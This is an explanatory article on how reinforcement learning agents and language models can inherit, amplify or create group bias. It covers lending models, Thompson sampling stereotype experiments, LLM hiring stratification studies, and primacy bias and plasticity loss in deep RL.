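# Do Reinforcement Learning Agents Inherit Historical Bias from Their Training Experience?

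## What would it mean for a learning agent to inherit bias?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a number that scores each result, and gradually learns to choose actions that score well. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs and robots, to choose what a website recommends next, and to shape chatbots' answers. Researchers have also proposed it for decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview.

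A reinforcement learning agent learns how to act from experience, not from hand-written rules. That experience depends on past events, such as which applicants a bank accepted, what incomes people had, and which options the agent happened to try first. The question of inherited bias is whether the unfairness and accidents in that history affect what the agent does, and how far anyone can remove their effects.

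### A lender as a learning agent

*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) models a bank's loan decisions, made one applicant at a time, as a reinforcement learning problem. The *state* is the situation in which the bank decides, here its current belief about how likely the applicant is to repay. The *action* is to offer the loan or refuse it. The *reward* is the bank's profit minus a penalty for risk. The agent learns a *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

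The belief consists of two numbers, α and β, which work like running counts of repayments and defaults. The estimated chance of repayment is α / (α + β), so it is 75 percent for an applicant with α = 3 and β = 1. If the bank lends and the applicant repays, α rises to 4 and the estimate to 80 percent. If the applicant defaults, β rises to 2 and the estimate drops to 60 percent. If the bank refuses, it learns nothing and the estimate stays at 75 percent. Wen and colleagues also model the possibility that a refused applicant turns to more expensive credit and becomes less able to repay later. In that case, they add to β after the refusal.

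The agent's aim is to maximise the *discounted return* that it can expect, which takes in later rewards as well as the next one:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count.

This factor can determine whether someone gets a loan. Suppose the bank charges 30 percent interest, loses the whole sum in a default and considers only expected profit. Lending one dollar to the 75 percent applicant earns an expected 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 100 = −2.5 cents, so a bank that considers only this loan refuses. But the applicant has a 75 percent chance of repaying, which would raise the estimate to 80 percent, and a second loan would then earn an expected 0.80 × 30 − 0.20 × 100 = 4 cents. With γ = 0.9, the two loans together are worth −2.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 4 = 0.2 cents and the bank lends,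 but with γ = 0.8 they are worth −0.1 cents and it refuses.

The patient bank's first loan is an example of *exploration*, which means choosing an option to learn about it, not because it currently looks best. *Exploitation* means choosing whatever currently looks best. The simplest setting where the two conflict is the *bandit*, a repeated choice among options whose payoffs are unknown (the name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine). *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes a bandit as a reinforcement learning problem with only one state. The general form, with many states and actions that affect which state comes next, is a *Markov decision process*. A bank that repeatedly chooses between two loan products faces a bandit problem, which becomes a Markov decision process if the bank's refusals also change what applicants can later repay.

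In *supervised learning*, the most common kind of machine learning, a program studies a fixed set of examples with the right answers attached, such as old loan files marked "repaid" or "defaulted". A reinforcement learning agent gets a score only for the action it took, and its choices affect which data it sees next. If the agent refuses the 75 percent applicant today, its estimate will still be 75 percent tomorrow, and it will refuse again. An agent that acts on a mistaken belief about a group of people can therefore prevent itself from seeing the evidence that would have corrected it.

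*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of lending on this point. A bank cannot know whether an applicant it refused would have repaid (the problem of *selective labels*), and it may have less data on people whom banks excluded in the past. More exploration is the obvious remedy, but it creates a problem in lending that it does not create in games or robotics: exploration brings chance into decisions, so two similar applicants can get different answers. Lee and colleagues warn that this could violate discrimination law.

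### Three things people call bias

*Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of how researchers use the word "bias", found that they use it in very many senses, often without defining it. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use an older, neutral sense in which bias is deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. In their figures, women made up 7.8 percent of aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists, so both professions deviate from the population at large. Whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on further facts and on an argument about what the standard should be.

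For a learning agent, three senses need keeping apart: statistical bias, group disparity and path dependence. Each can occur without the other two.

An estimate has *statistical bias* when it is off target on average, over many repetitions. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that reward-seeking choice produces such estimates by itself. Imagine two loan products, open to everybody on the same terms, each of which succeeds half the time. The bank tries each once and then uses the one with the better record for its third loan, taking product 1 if they tie. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the true success rates, the average error in the bank's records is

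product 1: −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂  
product 2: −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁)

With both rates at 0.5, each error is −0.0625, so two products that each succeed 50 percent of the time have estimated success rates of 43.75 percent on average. This happens because a product that starts with a lucky result gets more trials, which pull its average back towards the true rate, while one that starts with an unlucky result may get no more trials, so its average stays too low. Nie and colleagues proved that any procedure that favours options with better records will not overestimate any option on average, provided that, when there are more than two options, one option's results do not affect the choice among the others.

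Group membership plays no part in this example, so no group of people is disadvantaged. The final policy also need not depend on luck. Nie and colleagues also ran an algorithm that gives extra weight to options it has seldom tried, and it found the best option, although its estimates of the inferior ones could stay too low.

A *group disparity* is a difference between groups in how a system treats them or in how often it errs about them. It can arise even when every estimate is correct. Suppose a bank knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying, and one group repays less often because employers have long paid its members less. A policy that maximises profit will approve a smaller share of that group, regardless of the order in which people apply. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, call this *societal bias*. The data may be representative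 and accurate and still record objectionable social structures. Collecting more of the same data does not help, because the data already describe the applicants accurately.

*Historical bias* is a group disparity or distortion in past decisions or conditions that the training experience records. It includes both accurate records of an unequal world and records that past prejudice distorted. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the difference in average income between men and women as an example. Its definition includes a value judgement, because it requires that a variable depend on a sensitive characteristic when in principle it should not.

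*Path dependence* means that the final policy depends on the order and accidents of early experience, not only on the facts of the environment. According to Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, the idea began as the claim that a small initial advantage or a few random shocks could alter the course of history. In a pure case, two loan products each earn exactly five dollars every time, and a bank tries both, then stays with whichever it tried first unless the other does better. The bank's estimates are exact and no group loses, yet its final policy depends on which product came first. The effect must last. *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* separates processes in which early conditions continue to matter from those in which recent history does. If a bad month makes a bank cautious and the caution wears off, that is not path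 dependence in the strict sense.

In real lending, the three problems tend to occur together. Wen and colleagues note that if banks lent less often to a minority in the past, there may be less data on how reliably its members repay, and a policy trained on that data may wrongly label them as higher risk and refuse them. The estimate is then wrong, the groups fare differently, and early refusals lead to more refusals. Distinguishing the problems still matters because exploration can correct a bad estimate or undo an early accident, but it doesn't address a disparity that rests on accurate knowledge of an unequal world.

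### Two measures of group disparity

*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates across groups. *Equal opportunity*, which comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires equal approval rates among those applicants who would repay. In symbols, for groups A and B:

demographic parity: Pr(approved | A) = Pr(approved | B)  
equal opportunity: Pr(approved | A, would repay) = Pr(approved | B, would repay)

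The two can come apart completely, as with these two imaginary banks, each with 100 applicants from either group.

| Bank | Group | Would repay | Approved | Approved and would repay | Approval rate | Approval rate among those who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 75 | 60 | 60 | 60% | 80% |
| X | B | 50 | 60 | 30 | 60% | 60% |
| Y | A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75% | 100% |
| Y | B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 100% |

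Bank X chooses borrowers well in group A and at random in group B. It satisfies demographic parity, but a creditworthy member of B has a 60 percent chance of getting a loan, compared with 80 percent in A, and half of B's loans go to people who will default. Hardt and colleagues raised this objection to demographic parity and noted that the pattern can arise naturally when there is little training data for a group.

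Bank Y has perfect foresight and lends to exactly those who would repay. It satisfies equal opportunity but fails demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues see this as a second flaw in demographic parity, since it rules out even a perfectly accurate predictor when repayment rates differ between groups. But their argument takes the repayment rates as given. If B's lower rate is a result of past exclusion, Bank Y satisfies equal opportunity and still reproduces the historical disparity in its lending. Equal opportunity is also harder to check than demographic parity, because it depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid.

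Both measures were designed for one-off decisions. To adapt them to an agent that acts over time, Wen and colleagues keep two scores, one for the bank (its reward) and one for the applicant (1 for a loan offer, 0 for a refusal). A policy satisfies demographic parity if both groups have the same discounted average of applicants' scores over the whole future, which includes the effects of earlier decisions on later ability to repay. An unconstrained Markov decision process always has a deterministic best policy, but they prove that the best policy under this constraint may have to randomise, and that in some problems no policy satisfies the constraint. In the lending problem such a policy always exists, because the bank can ignore what it knows about applicants and offer everyone a loan with the same probability.

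Rates also take time to settle. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes an employer who has seen three candidates from each of two groups and hired one from group A and two from group B. The hiring rates are one third and two thirds, but after only six decisions that difference is no evidence of unfairness. Fixing an end date for the count creates a different problem, because an algorithm could keep the rates equal until then and discriminate afterwards.

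There are many other definitions. Reuel and Ma found that those used in reinforcement learning are highly inconsistent and that some are mutually exclusive. Some fairness research covers topics unrelated to discrimination, such as sharing capacity in computer networks. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) separates this work from research on demographic groups.

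### Inheriting, amplifying and creating

An agent *inherits* a bias when its trained policy reproduces one that was already in its data, reward or starting model. It *amplifies* a bias when the policy shows a larger disparity than the source did, and *creates* one when the source had none. Suppose a bank's loan officers approved 70 percent of creditworthy applicants in group A and 60 percent in group B. A policy trained on their decisions inherits the bias if it keeps the 10-point gap and amplifies it if it widens the gap to 25 points. If the officers had approved 65 percent in both groups, the policy would have created any gap it showed.

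Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have created new biases in an experiment. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had models allocate tasks among artificial demographic groups that did not differ in any relevant way. The models came to sort the groups into different tasks, less fairly than human participants did, and the effect was stronger in newer and larger models. Because the groups were invented, the models are very unlikely to have learned these prejudices from their training text. But they may well have learned a habit of exploring too little, which is how psychologists explain the same effect in people. The sorting reliably decreased when the models were given an explicit incentive to explore. A bias that an agent creates can therefore still depend on a tendency it inherited from training.

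The categories are even harder to tell apart when several models interact. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can amplify individual models' biases, introduce new ones or override the models' existing preferences.

If designers can retrain an agent, they can test fairly directly whether it inherited a bias or created one, by swapping the group labels in the training records and training again. An inherited bias should move with the labels, while a bias that grew out of early luck will fall on different groups in different runs. That second kind may average out to nothing over many runs, but the bank uses the agent from only one run, so applicants still face that agent's bias.

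History can influence an agent's policy in several ways. Early luck can steer an exploring agent away from a good option, and neural network training can preserve the influence of early data after conditions have changed. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from recorded decisions without trying new ones, so all its experience reflects the habits of past decision-makers. The designers' choice of reward also influences the policy, as do *feedback loops*, in which a system's decisions shape the data it next learns from. These loops can occur with recommender systems and lenders. Language models are also influenced by the preferences of the human raters who guide their training (*reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF) and by whatever the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning begins, absorbed from its training text.

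## Can an agent with no prejudice acquire one from early luck?

An agent can begin with the same beliefs about every group, receive accurate feedback and still end up treating equal groups unequally. Bai et al. (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, demonstrated this first with a simulated agent and then with 2,404 people. In their task, a newcomer arrives in a city with four groups of residents. In each round the newcomer asks a member of one group for help and either gets it (a reward of 1) or doesn't (a reward of 0). Members of all four groups help 90 percent of the time. The newcomer therefore faces a bandit problem with four equally good options, but doesn't know they are equal.

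### How Thompson sampling settles on a favourite

The simulated agent used *Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933 that leaves exploration partly to chance. For each group the agent keeps two counts, α for successes and β for failures, much as Wen and colleagues' bank did for each applicant. The counts define a *beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is in light of the record so far. The curve is wide when the agent has little evidence and narrows as evidence comes in. Each round then has three steps:

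1. The agent draws one number at random from each group's curve.
2. It chooses the group whose number is highest.
3. It adds 1 to that group's α after a success or to its β after a failure, and leaves the other groups' counts alone.

The agent thus chooses each group with a probability equal to the chance that the group is best, given the evidence so far. Groups with short records still get some turns because their wide curves sometimes yield high numbers.

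Every group starts with α and β both equal to 1, a Beta(1,1) distribution. All success rates from 0 to 1 are then equally plausible, the estimate α / (α + β) is 0.5, and each group has a 25 percent chance of selection. If the agent happens to pick the red group and gets help, red moves to Beta(2,1) and its estimate rises to 0.67, while the other three stay at 0.5. A second success would raise red's estimate to 0.75, and a failure would return it to 0.5.

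If red has succeeded n times in a row and the agent has not yet tried the other groups, the chance that it picks red next is (n + 1) / (n + 4). That is 40 percent after one success, 50 percent after two and 79 percent after ten, when each of the other groups has only a 7 percent chance. The agent has favourable evidence about red and no evidence, good or bad, about the others, because it learns only about the groups it picks. Since 90 percent of requests succeed, long runs of success are common, and the agent tends to keep picking the first group to have one.

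Bai et al. ran 50 simulations of 40 rounds each. The agent concentrated on one group and rated it above the others, although all four were the same. A second agent, which picked groups at random, visited all four equally and estimated their success rates more accurately. The mathematically optimal strategy for a 40-round game gave results consistent with the first agent's, so the bias isn't specific to Thompson sampling.

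The agent has "no prejudice" only in the sense that it expects the same from every group. It expects 0.5 when the true value is 0.9, so any group it has not tested looks worse than one it has. An agent that confidently expected 0.95 from every group would tend to move on to the next one, because even a good group would fall slightly short of its expectation. The result therefore depends on a low starting expectation as well as on generous rewards.

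Inherited prejudice can also add to the effect of luck. In another version of the simulation, one group started with a prior that favoured it, Beta(10,1). This gave the group a 77 percent chance of being selected in the first round, and the agent settled on it faster than it had settled on a favourite without the head start.

### People in the same position

In their first experiment, Bai et al. recruited 399 people online to play a game called "Explore Toma City". Players met four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and in each round picked one person to help them build a small business, earning a cent for every success. In one version, all groups helped 90 percent of the time and players chose their own partners. On average, they picked the group they rated best 22 times out of 40 and the group they rated worst 5 times. Asked afterward how often out of 100 each group would help,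 they gave average answers of 86 for the top group and 42 for the bottom one. Players whose partners the program picked at random gave average answers of 93 and 76. Ranking each player's groups before averaging produces some gap by chance, so the relevant comparison is between the two sets of players, whose gaps were 44 and 17 points.

The second experiment, with 2,005 people, separated the effect of choosing from the effect of the evidence it produces. Some players only watched a replay of another player's choices and results. Their average estimates ranged from 89 down to 54, a slightly wider spread than among players who chose for themselves. Skewed evidence is therefore enough to produce the distortion, and an agent that learns from someone else's records can pick it up without making any choices.

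In the versions where the groups really differed, with success rates of 10, 30, 50 and 90 percent, both the simulated agent and the players found the best group and made more accurate estimates. However, their impressions of the least visited group stayed wrong.

### Early disappointment

The agent in Toma City neglected groups that had given it no bad experiences. A bad first experience can also stop an agent from learning more. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after the cat that gets burnt once and then avoids cold stoves too. Bai et al. explain that people who falsely believe others are untrustworthy avoid them, and so never see evidence that the belief is wrong.

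Suppose an employer can always fill a post through an agency whose workers succeed 45 percent of the time, or hire from an unfamiliar group whose members succeed 75 percent of the time. The employer starts with an estimate of 0.5 for the group, so it tries one person. This first hire has a 25 percent chance of failing. If that happens, the estimate drops to 0.33, and an employer that goes by its current estimates returns to the agency. It never hires from the group again, so the estimate stays at 0.33. An employer that overestimated the group would keep hiring from it and learn the true rate. Hiring this way corrects overestimates but not underestimates, which is also why the estimates that Nie and colleagues studied were too low on average.

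### Language models as hiring consultants

Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, turned the city game into a hiring game. Its twenty jobs fall into four classes, based on the warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers on competence only, childcare aides on warmth only, and janitors on neither. The agent can now generalise between jobs that share features, so if a member of one group fails as a doctor, it also lowers its estimate of that group's chances as veterinarians. Every candidate has a 90 percent chance of success in every job, yet both simulated agents and human players sorted the groups into different kinds of work. A group could acquire a reputation for a type of job, which is closer to real stereotypes than a reputation for being good or bad in general.

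Wu and colleagues found that language models create new biases in this hiring game. The researchers tell the model that it is a consultant to the mayor and will earn a point for each good hire. In each of 40 rounds, one Tufa, one Aima, one Reku and one Weki apply for a job. The model picks one and is told whether it earned the point. The researchers ran the game 30 times for every combination of model and prompting style, with the jobs in a new order each time. In the "direct" style the model only answers, and in the *chain-of-thought* style it writes out its reasoning first.

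Their main measure, the *stratification index* (SI), uses *entropy*, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

H(g) = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ  
SI = average over runs of [2 − average over groups of H(g)]

Here pⱼ is the share of group g's hires in job class j. A group with a quarter of its hires in each class has the maximum entropy, 2, and adds nothing to the index. If all of a group's hires are in one class, its entropy is 0. The index therefore runs from 0 to 2.

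| Who made the hires | SI |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, chain of thought | 0.89 |
| Frontier models, mean | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because a group gets only about ten hires in a game, and ten random hires rarely spread evenly. The human score corresponds to each group having 70 percent of its hires in one class, 20 percent in a second and 10 percent in a third. The models' mean corresponds to 85 percent in one class and 15 percent in another.

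Newer and larger models scored higher in every family the researchers compared. When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard bias test made up of isolated questions, did worse on this test. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, quotes the researchers' explanation that better models "draw more precise inferences about past outcomes", so they respond to early successes where a weaker model might choose at random. The pattern has continued with later releases. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, from July 2026, lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models in the test, and puts the models' sorting at 65 percent above the human level.

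The index detects segregation by type of work but not exclusion, which was the main effect in the earlier city game. If a model gave all 40 jobs to the Tufa, it would shut out the other three groups entirely, but the index would show no stratification because the Tufa's hires would be spread evenly over the job classes. A low score for an older model could mean that it treated the groups evenly, or that it ignored the feedback and kept naming the same group.

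### Did the models bring the pattern with them?

Wu and colleagues compared each group's jobs across runs to separate inherited associations from early luck. Their measure is 0 when the pattern repeats exactly and rises as the patterns diverge. It averaged 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people, so the patterns mostly changed from run to run.

When the researchers replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates and chose jobs with matching stereotypes, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted candidates heavily by group, with indices from 1.21 to 1.52. But the measure of variation between runs fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. The same groups kept ending up in the same jobs, which points to stereotypes inherited from training text. The meaning of a label can evidently influence a model's exploration before it receives any feedback.

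That comparison raises a doubt about one of the most striking results. Claude Sonnet 4 with direct answers had a run-to-run score of 0.30 even with the invented groups, as low as some of the scores for real ones. The researchers also asked five of the models to make single hires with no feedback, 400 per model and prompting style, and calculated the index for the pooled results. The scores ranged from 0.026 to 0.234, and Claude Sonnet 4's direct answers scored highest. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models began without associations, because every score is below the random baseline of 0.25. But that baseline comes from games of 40 hires, and chance produces far less unevenness in 400. If the four groups got similar numbers of hires, random choice would give about 0.02. The conclusion looks sound for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored about 0.04 in both styles, but part of Claude Sonnet 4's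 sorting may have been there from the start.

*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) reports that new stereotypes can emerge when language models work together, and suggests that biased training data are not the only cause.

### What reduced the sorting

Several obvious remedies did little. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the index in most frontier models, but often by too little to be statistically significant. Wu and colleagues also tested four models at a higher *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random. Three did not change significantly, and the fourth still sorted more than people do. More random wording does not seem to replace deliberately trying an untested group. The effect also appeared in other scenarios. Models that assigned refugees to cities averaged 1.13, and models that assigned conscripts to army camps averaged 1.26, although neither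 task awarded points.

Better information about individuals helped more. In the refugee task, adding each person's age lowered the index by 0.43 on average, adding education by 0.59, and adding both by 0.70. Hair colour and tattoo shape together lowered it by only 0.42. The models relied less on ethnicity when they had more relevant features to explain a success or failure, but Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7.

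The researchers also tried four changes to the instructions. Telling the model to be fair, describing it as an assistant that values equality, or describing the city as one that values diversity sometimes reduced the sorting. Money worked much better. In the fourth version the mayor pays a bonus on every hire of

1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of people from the same group whom the model has already hired for that class of job. The first Tufa in a class earns a bonus of 1, the second earns 0.5 and the fourth 0.25. A model that has already hired three Tufas in a class can therefore gain 0.75 of a point by turning to a group it has not yet used there, and since every candidate is equally able, it risks nothing by doing so. Almost all the models then scored below both random assignment and people who had the same incentive. Gemini remained biased.

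This is good evidence that the models can spread their hires when rewarded for doing so. It is weaker evidence that exploration corrected a false belief, because the bonus directly rewards the even spread that the index measures. A model could earn the bonus while still rating Wekis as bad doctors. The term *exploration bonus* usually means a reward for choosing options the agent knows little about, and economists have tested such bonuses on real job applications. The diversity bonus also lowered the success rate when Wu and colleagues gave each group a class of jobs it was truly suited to, because the bonus penalised correct matches.

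### Learning within a conversation

A reinforcement learning agent usually learns through changes to its network's *weights*, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. In these experiments the language models' weights stayed fixed, and everything a model had learned about the Tufa was in the text of the conversation. A new conversation would therefore start without the stereotype.

The experiments therefore show how a trained model explores, but not whether training on such outcomes would produce the same stereotypes in its weights. The simulated agents of Bai et al. are closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, since only their beliefs guide them and those beliefs carry over from round to round. Whether a language model's early impressions persist depends largely on its memory. A hiring assistant that keeps notes on past hires could carry an early impression from one vacancy to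 the next, and Wu and colleagues point out that developers are building agents with this kind of persistent state. The effect remained when two models used a standard agent framework and made each assignment through a software tool, with GPT-4o scoring 1.11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.42.

### When groups differ or success is rare

Because all the groups were equally able, any way of filling the jobs had the same expected score. The reward therefore did not discourage the model from segregating the groups, and someone who looked only at the number of good hires could not have detected the segregation.

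Wu and colleagues also ran a test in which the groups did differ. Each group had a 90 percent success rate in one class of jobs and 85, 80 and 75 percent in the other three, with a different group best in each class. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. After 80 rounds, which the instructions announced in advance, the figure was 26.2 percent.

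The researchers blame the models' attachment to early results, and the lack of improvement supports this explanation. But the task is also very hard. If an employer spread 80 hires evenly, it would see each group five times in each job class, and picking the group with the best record would be right only about 39 percent of the time. Poor exploration explains the gap between 26 and 39 percent, and the rest of the failure comes from having so few hires to judge by.

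Scarce success also leads the agent to test every group. In the Thompson sampling game, a first failure cuts a group's chance of selection from 25 to 10 percent, while a first success raises it to 40 percent. When nearly everyone fails, the agent soon leaves whichever group it has just tried. The language models behaved similarly when the researchers cut every success rate from 90 to 10 percent. Llama 4 Maverick's index, for instance, fell to 0.31 with chain of thought, though it stayed at 1.23 with direct answers. In reality, success rates vary more from job to job. The same model scored 0.60 with chain of thought and 0.82 with direct answers when the rates ranged from 6 to 87 percent, based on GPT-4o's estimates of how many people could do each job.

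### What exploration guarantees

Thompson sampling comes with a mathematical guarantee about *regret*, the reward that an agent can expect to lose compared with always choosing the best option:

regret = expected reward from always choosing the best option − expected reward received

When one option is better than the rest, the regret of Thompson sampling grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The agent achieves this by continuing to test options that look worse, but less and less often.

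An agent that never explores has no such protection. Suppose it always picks the group with the higher estimate and stays with its current group when the estimates are tied. It starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each of two groups and first picks one whose true success rate is 60 percent, while the other's is 90 percent. There is a one-in-three chance that the first group's estimate never falls below 0.5, so that the agent never tries the better group. Language models may behave more like this agent than like Thompson sampling. Wu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models facing a bandit problem tended to fixate on the first option that gave a reward.

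For equal groups, however, the guarantee is empty. Regret is zero whatever the agent does, even if it deals with one group for ever. An extreme case makes the consequence easy to calculate. If every interaction with every group succeeds, the chance that Thompson sampling picks a given group next is

(successes with that group + 1) / (successes with all groups + 4)

This is the rule of a *Pólya urn*, in which someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The shares eventually settle at levels that depend on the early draws. With four groups, the most favoured one ends up with 52 percent of the choices on average and the least favoured with 6 percent. This unequal treatment is permanent, but the agent's estimates for all four groups converge on the correct value of 100 percent, so this is path dependence with no lasting statistical bias. At a success rate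 of 90 percent, the formula no longer holds exactly, because failures sometimes send the agent back to neglected groups.

An agent that adds an exploration bonus to each group's estimate will instead rotate among groups with similar records, because choosing a group reduces its bonus. Two methods with similar reward guarantees can therefore treat equal groups very differently, and a designer who compares them only by reward would have no reason to prefer the more even-handed one.

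All these guarantees also assume a single agent that lasts long enough to benefit from what it learns. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, drop that assumption. In their bandit model of a labour market, firms hire one after another and learn from earlier hires how workers' visible characteristics relate to skill in each group. Each firm takes the candidate who looks best now, because a risky hire would mostly inform later firms. If early data make a minority look less able than it is, firms rarely hire its members and the error tends to persist. Komiyama and Noda call this *perpetual underestimation*, and even a slight imbalance in group sizes often produces it. They propose subsidies for hires that yield useful information, or a version of the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to include a minority candidate among their finalists.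 Either measure can be temporary, since it is meant to supply the missing data.

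## Why does early training keep its influence after conditions change?

New evidence can correct a mistaken belief only if the agent can still learn from it. An agent that keeps counts of successes and failures can always do so. Ten successes followed by ten failures leave the same α and β as the reverse order, so the order of events does not affect its estimate. But most modern agents face too many different situations to keep counts for each one, so they use a neural network instead (*deep reinforcement learning*). Each update changes many of the network's weights at once, and its effect depends on where earlier updates left them. Two networks trained on the same data in a different order can therefore end up with different policies.

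### The primacy bias

Many deep reinforcement learning agents have a *replay buffer*, a store of past experiences. Each record holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the state that followed. The agent updates its network on records drawn at random from the buffer, so it can learn from the same experience many times. Old records have had more chances to come up. If an agent adds one record and draws one at every step, then by step T it has drawn record number i about

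ln(T / i)

times on average. After a million steps, that is 6.9 times for the 1,000th record and 0.7 times for the 500,000th. Designers can also raise the *replay ratio*, the number of updates per step, to get more out of scarce data. At the start of training, this means many updates on very few records.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) showed that an agent can overfit its earliest experiences and then learn less well from everything that follows, a problem the paper calls the *primacy bias*. An agent *overfits* when it matches particular examples so closely that it performs poorly elsewhere. The name comes from psychology. Mila's blog post on the work (2022) describes an experiment in which people thought better of "Steve" when a list of his traits began with "smart, diligent" than when the same list began with "jealous, impulsive".

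In the researchers' most extreme test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to run. After the agent collected 100 records, the researchers updated its network 100,000 times on those records, then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after collecting almost a million new records.

No practical system would train this way, but a milder version, with nine updates per step, also performed poorly on the same task. The researchers then gave that agent's replay buffer to a new network with random weights, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible score. The original agent had therefore collected good enough data, but its network could not learn from it. This is a different problem from early luck in a bandit, where the agent lacks evidence about the options it neglects.

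### Resetting the network

The remedy that Nikishin and colleagues propose is to replace the last layers of the network with fresh random weights from time to time, while keeping the replay buffer. They tried it on three standard algorithms:

| Algorithm and tasks | What they reset | Score without resets | Score with resets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 | 26% |
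| SAC, simulated robots | Whole network, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 | 31% |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 | 34% |

The scores are averages over the middle half of the results. For SAC, the margins of error with and without resets overlap. Performance drops after each reset but usually recovers fast, because the new weights can learn from everything in the buffer. Resets helped most at high replay ratios (SAC's score more than doubled at 32 updates per step). They didn't help on some tasks, such as cheetah running.

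Emptying the replay buffer as well as resetting the network made the agents perform much worse. Resetting only the network removes the effects of its earlier training but keeps the agent's stored experience. If a bank's records are distorted, a reset network will learn the same distortion again, so resets remedy path dependence but not historical bias.

### A dispute about the cause

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the overtraining test on a simpler task and came to a different explanation. Agents of this type estimate a value Q(s, a), the discounted return they can expect after taking action a in state s. Each update moves the estimate towards

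r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent would take there. The target thus includes one of the network's own guesses. If the agent has never tried a′, that guess may be much too high, and the update passes the error on to Q(s, a), which then feeds into other targets. New experience would normally expose the mistake, but none arrives during overtraining. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Hussing and colleagues found that the estimates kept growing to extreme levels, even for state-action pairs in the training data. An overfitted network would have got those right.

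They also found that recovery was slow but not impossible. When they rescaled the output of the network's inner layers to a fixed length, the agent began learning immediately after the overtraining. In ordinary training with many updates per step, the estimates could grow out of control at any time, not only at the start, so "primacy" is a somewhat misleading name for part of the problem. Adding resets to the rescaling helped further, so runaway estimates can't be the whole cause. On a set of very difficult simulated dog tasks, resets alone did no better than random behaviour, because a reset only helps an agent that has already collected useful experience.

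More recent work supports both accounts. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) added random noise to what three simulated robots observed. Such noise should average out if the network gives early and late records equal weight. Periodic resets improved performance on the two harder tasks, and their benefit grew with the noise across all three tasks. The networks lost most of their ability to learn very early in training, but in the hardest conditions runaway estimates did more damage than this loss.

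### Loss of plasticity

An agent unharmed by its early training can still become a poor learner later if its network gradually becomes less able to learn anything new. This *loss of plasticity* differs from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it knew, and from the primacy bias, which concerns the lasting effect of particular early experiences.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this loss first with pictures. They trained one network on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The network reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

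In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The standard algorithm, PPO, did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. It also failed when the friction stayed the same. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt. A reinforcement learning agent's data changes as its behaviour changes, so its network has to keep adapting even when the environment stays the same.

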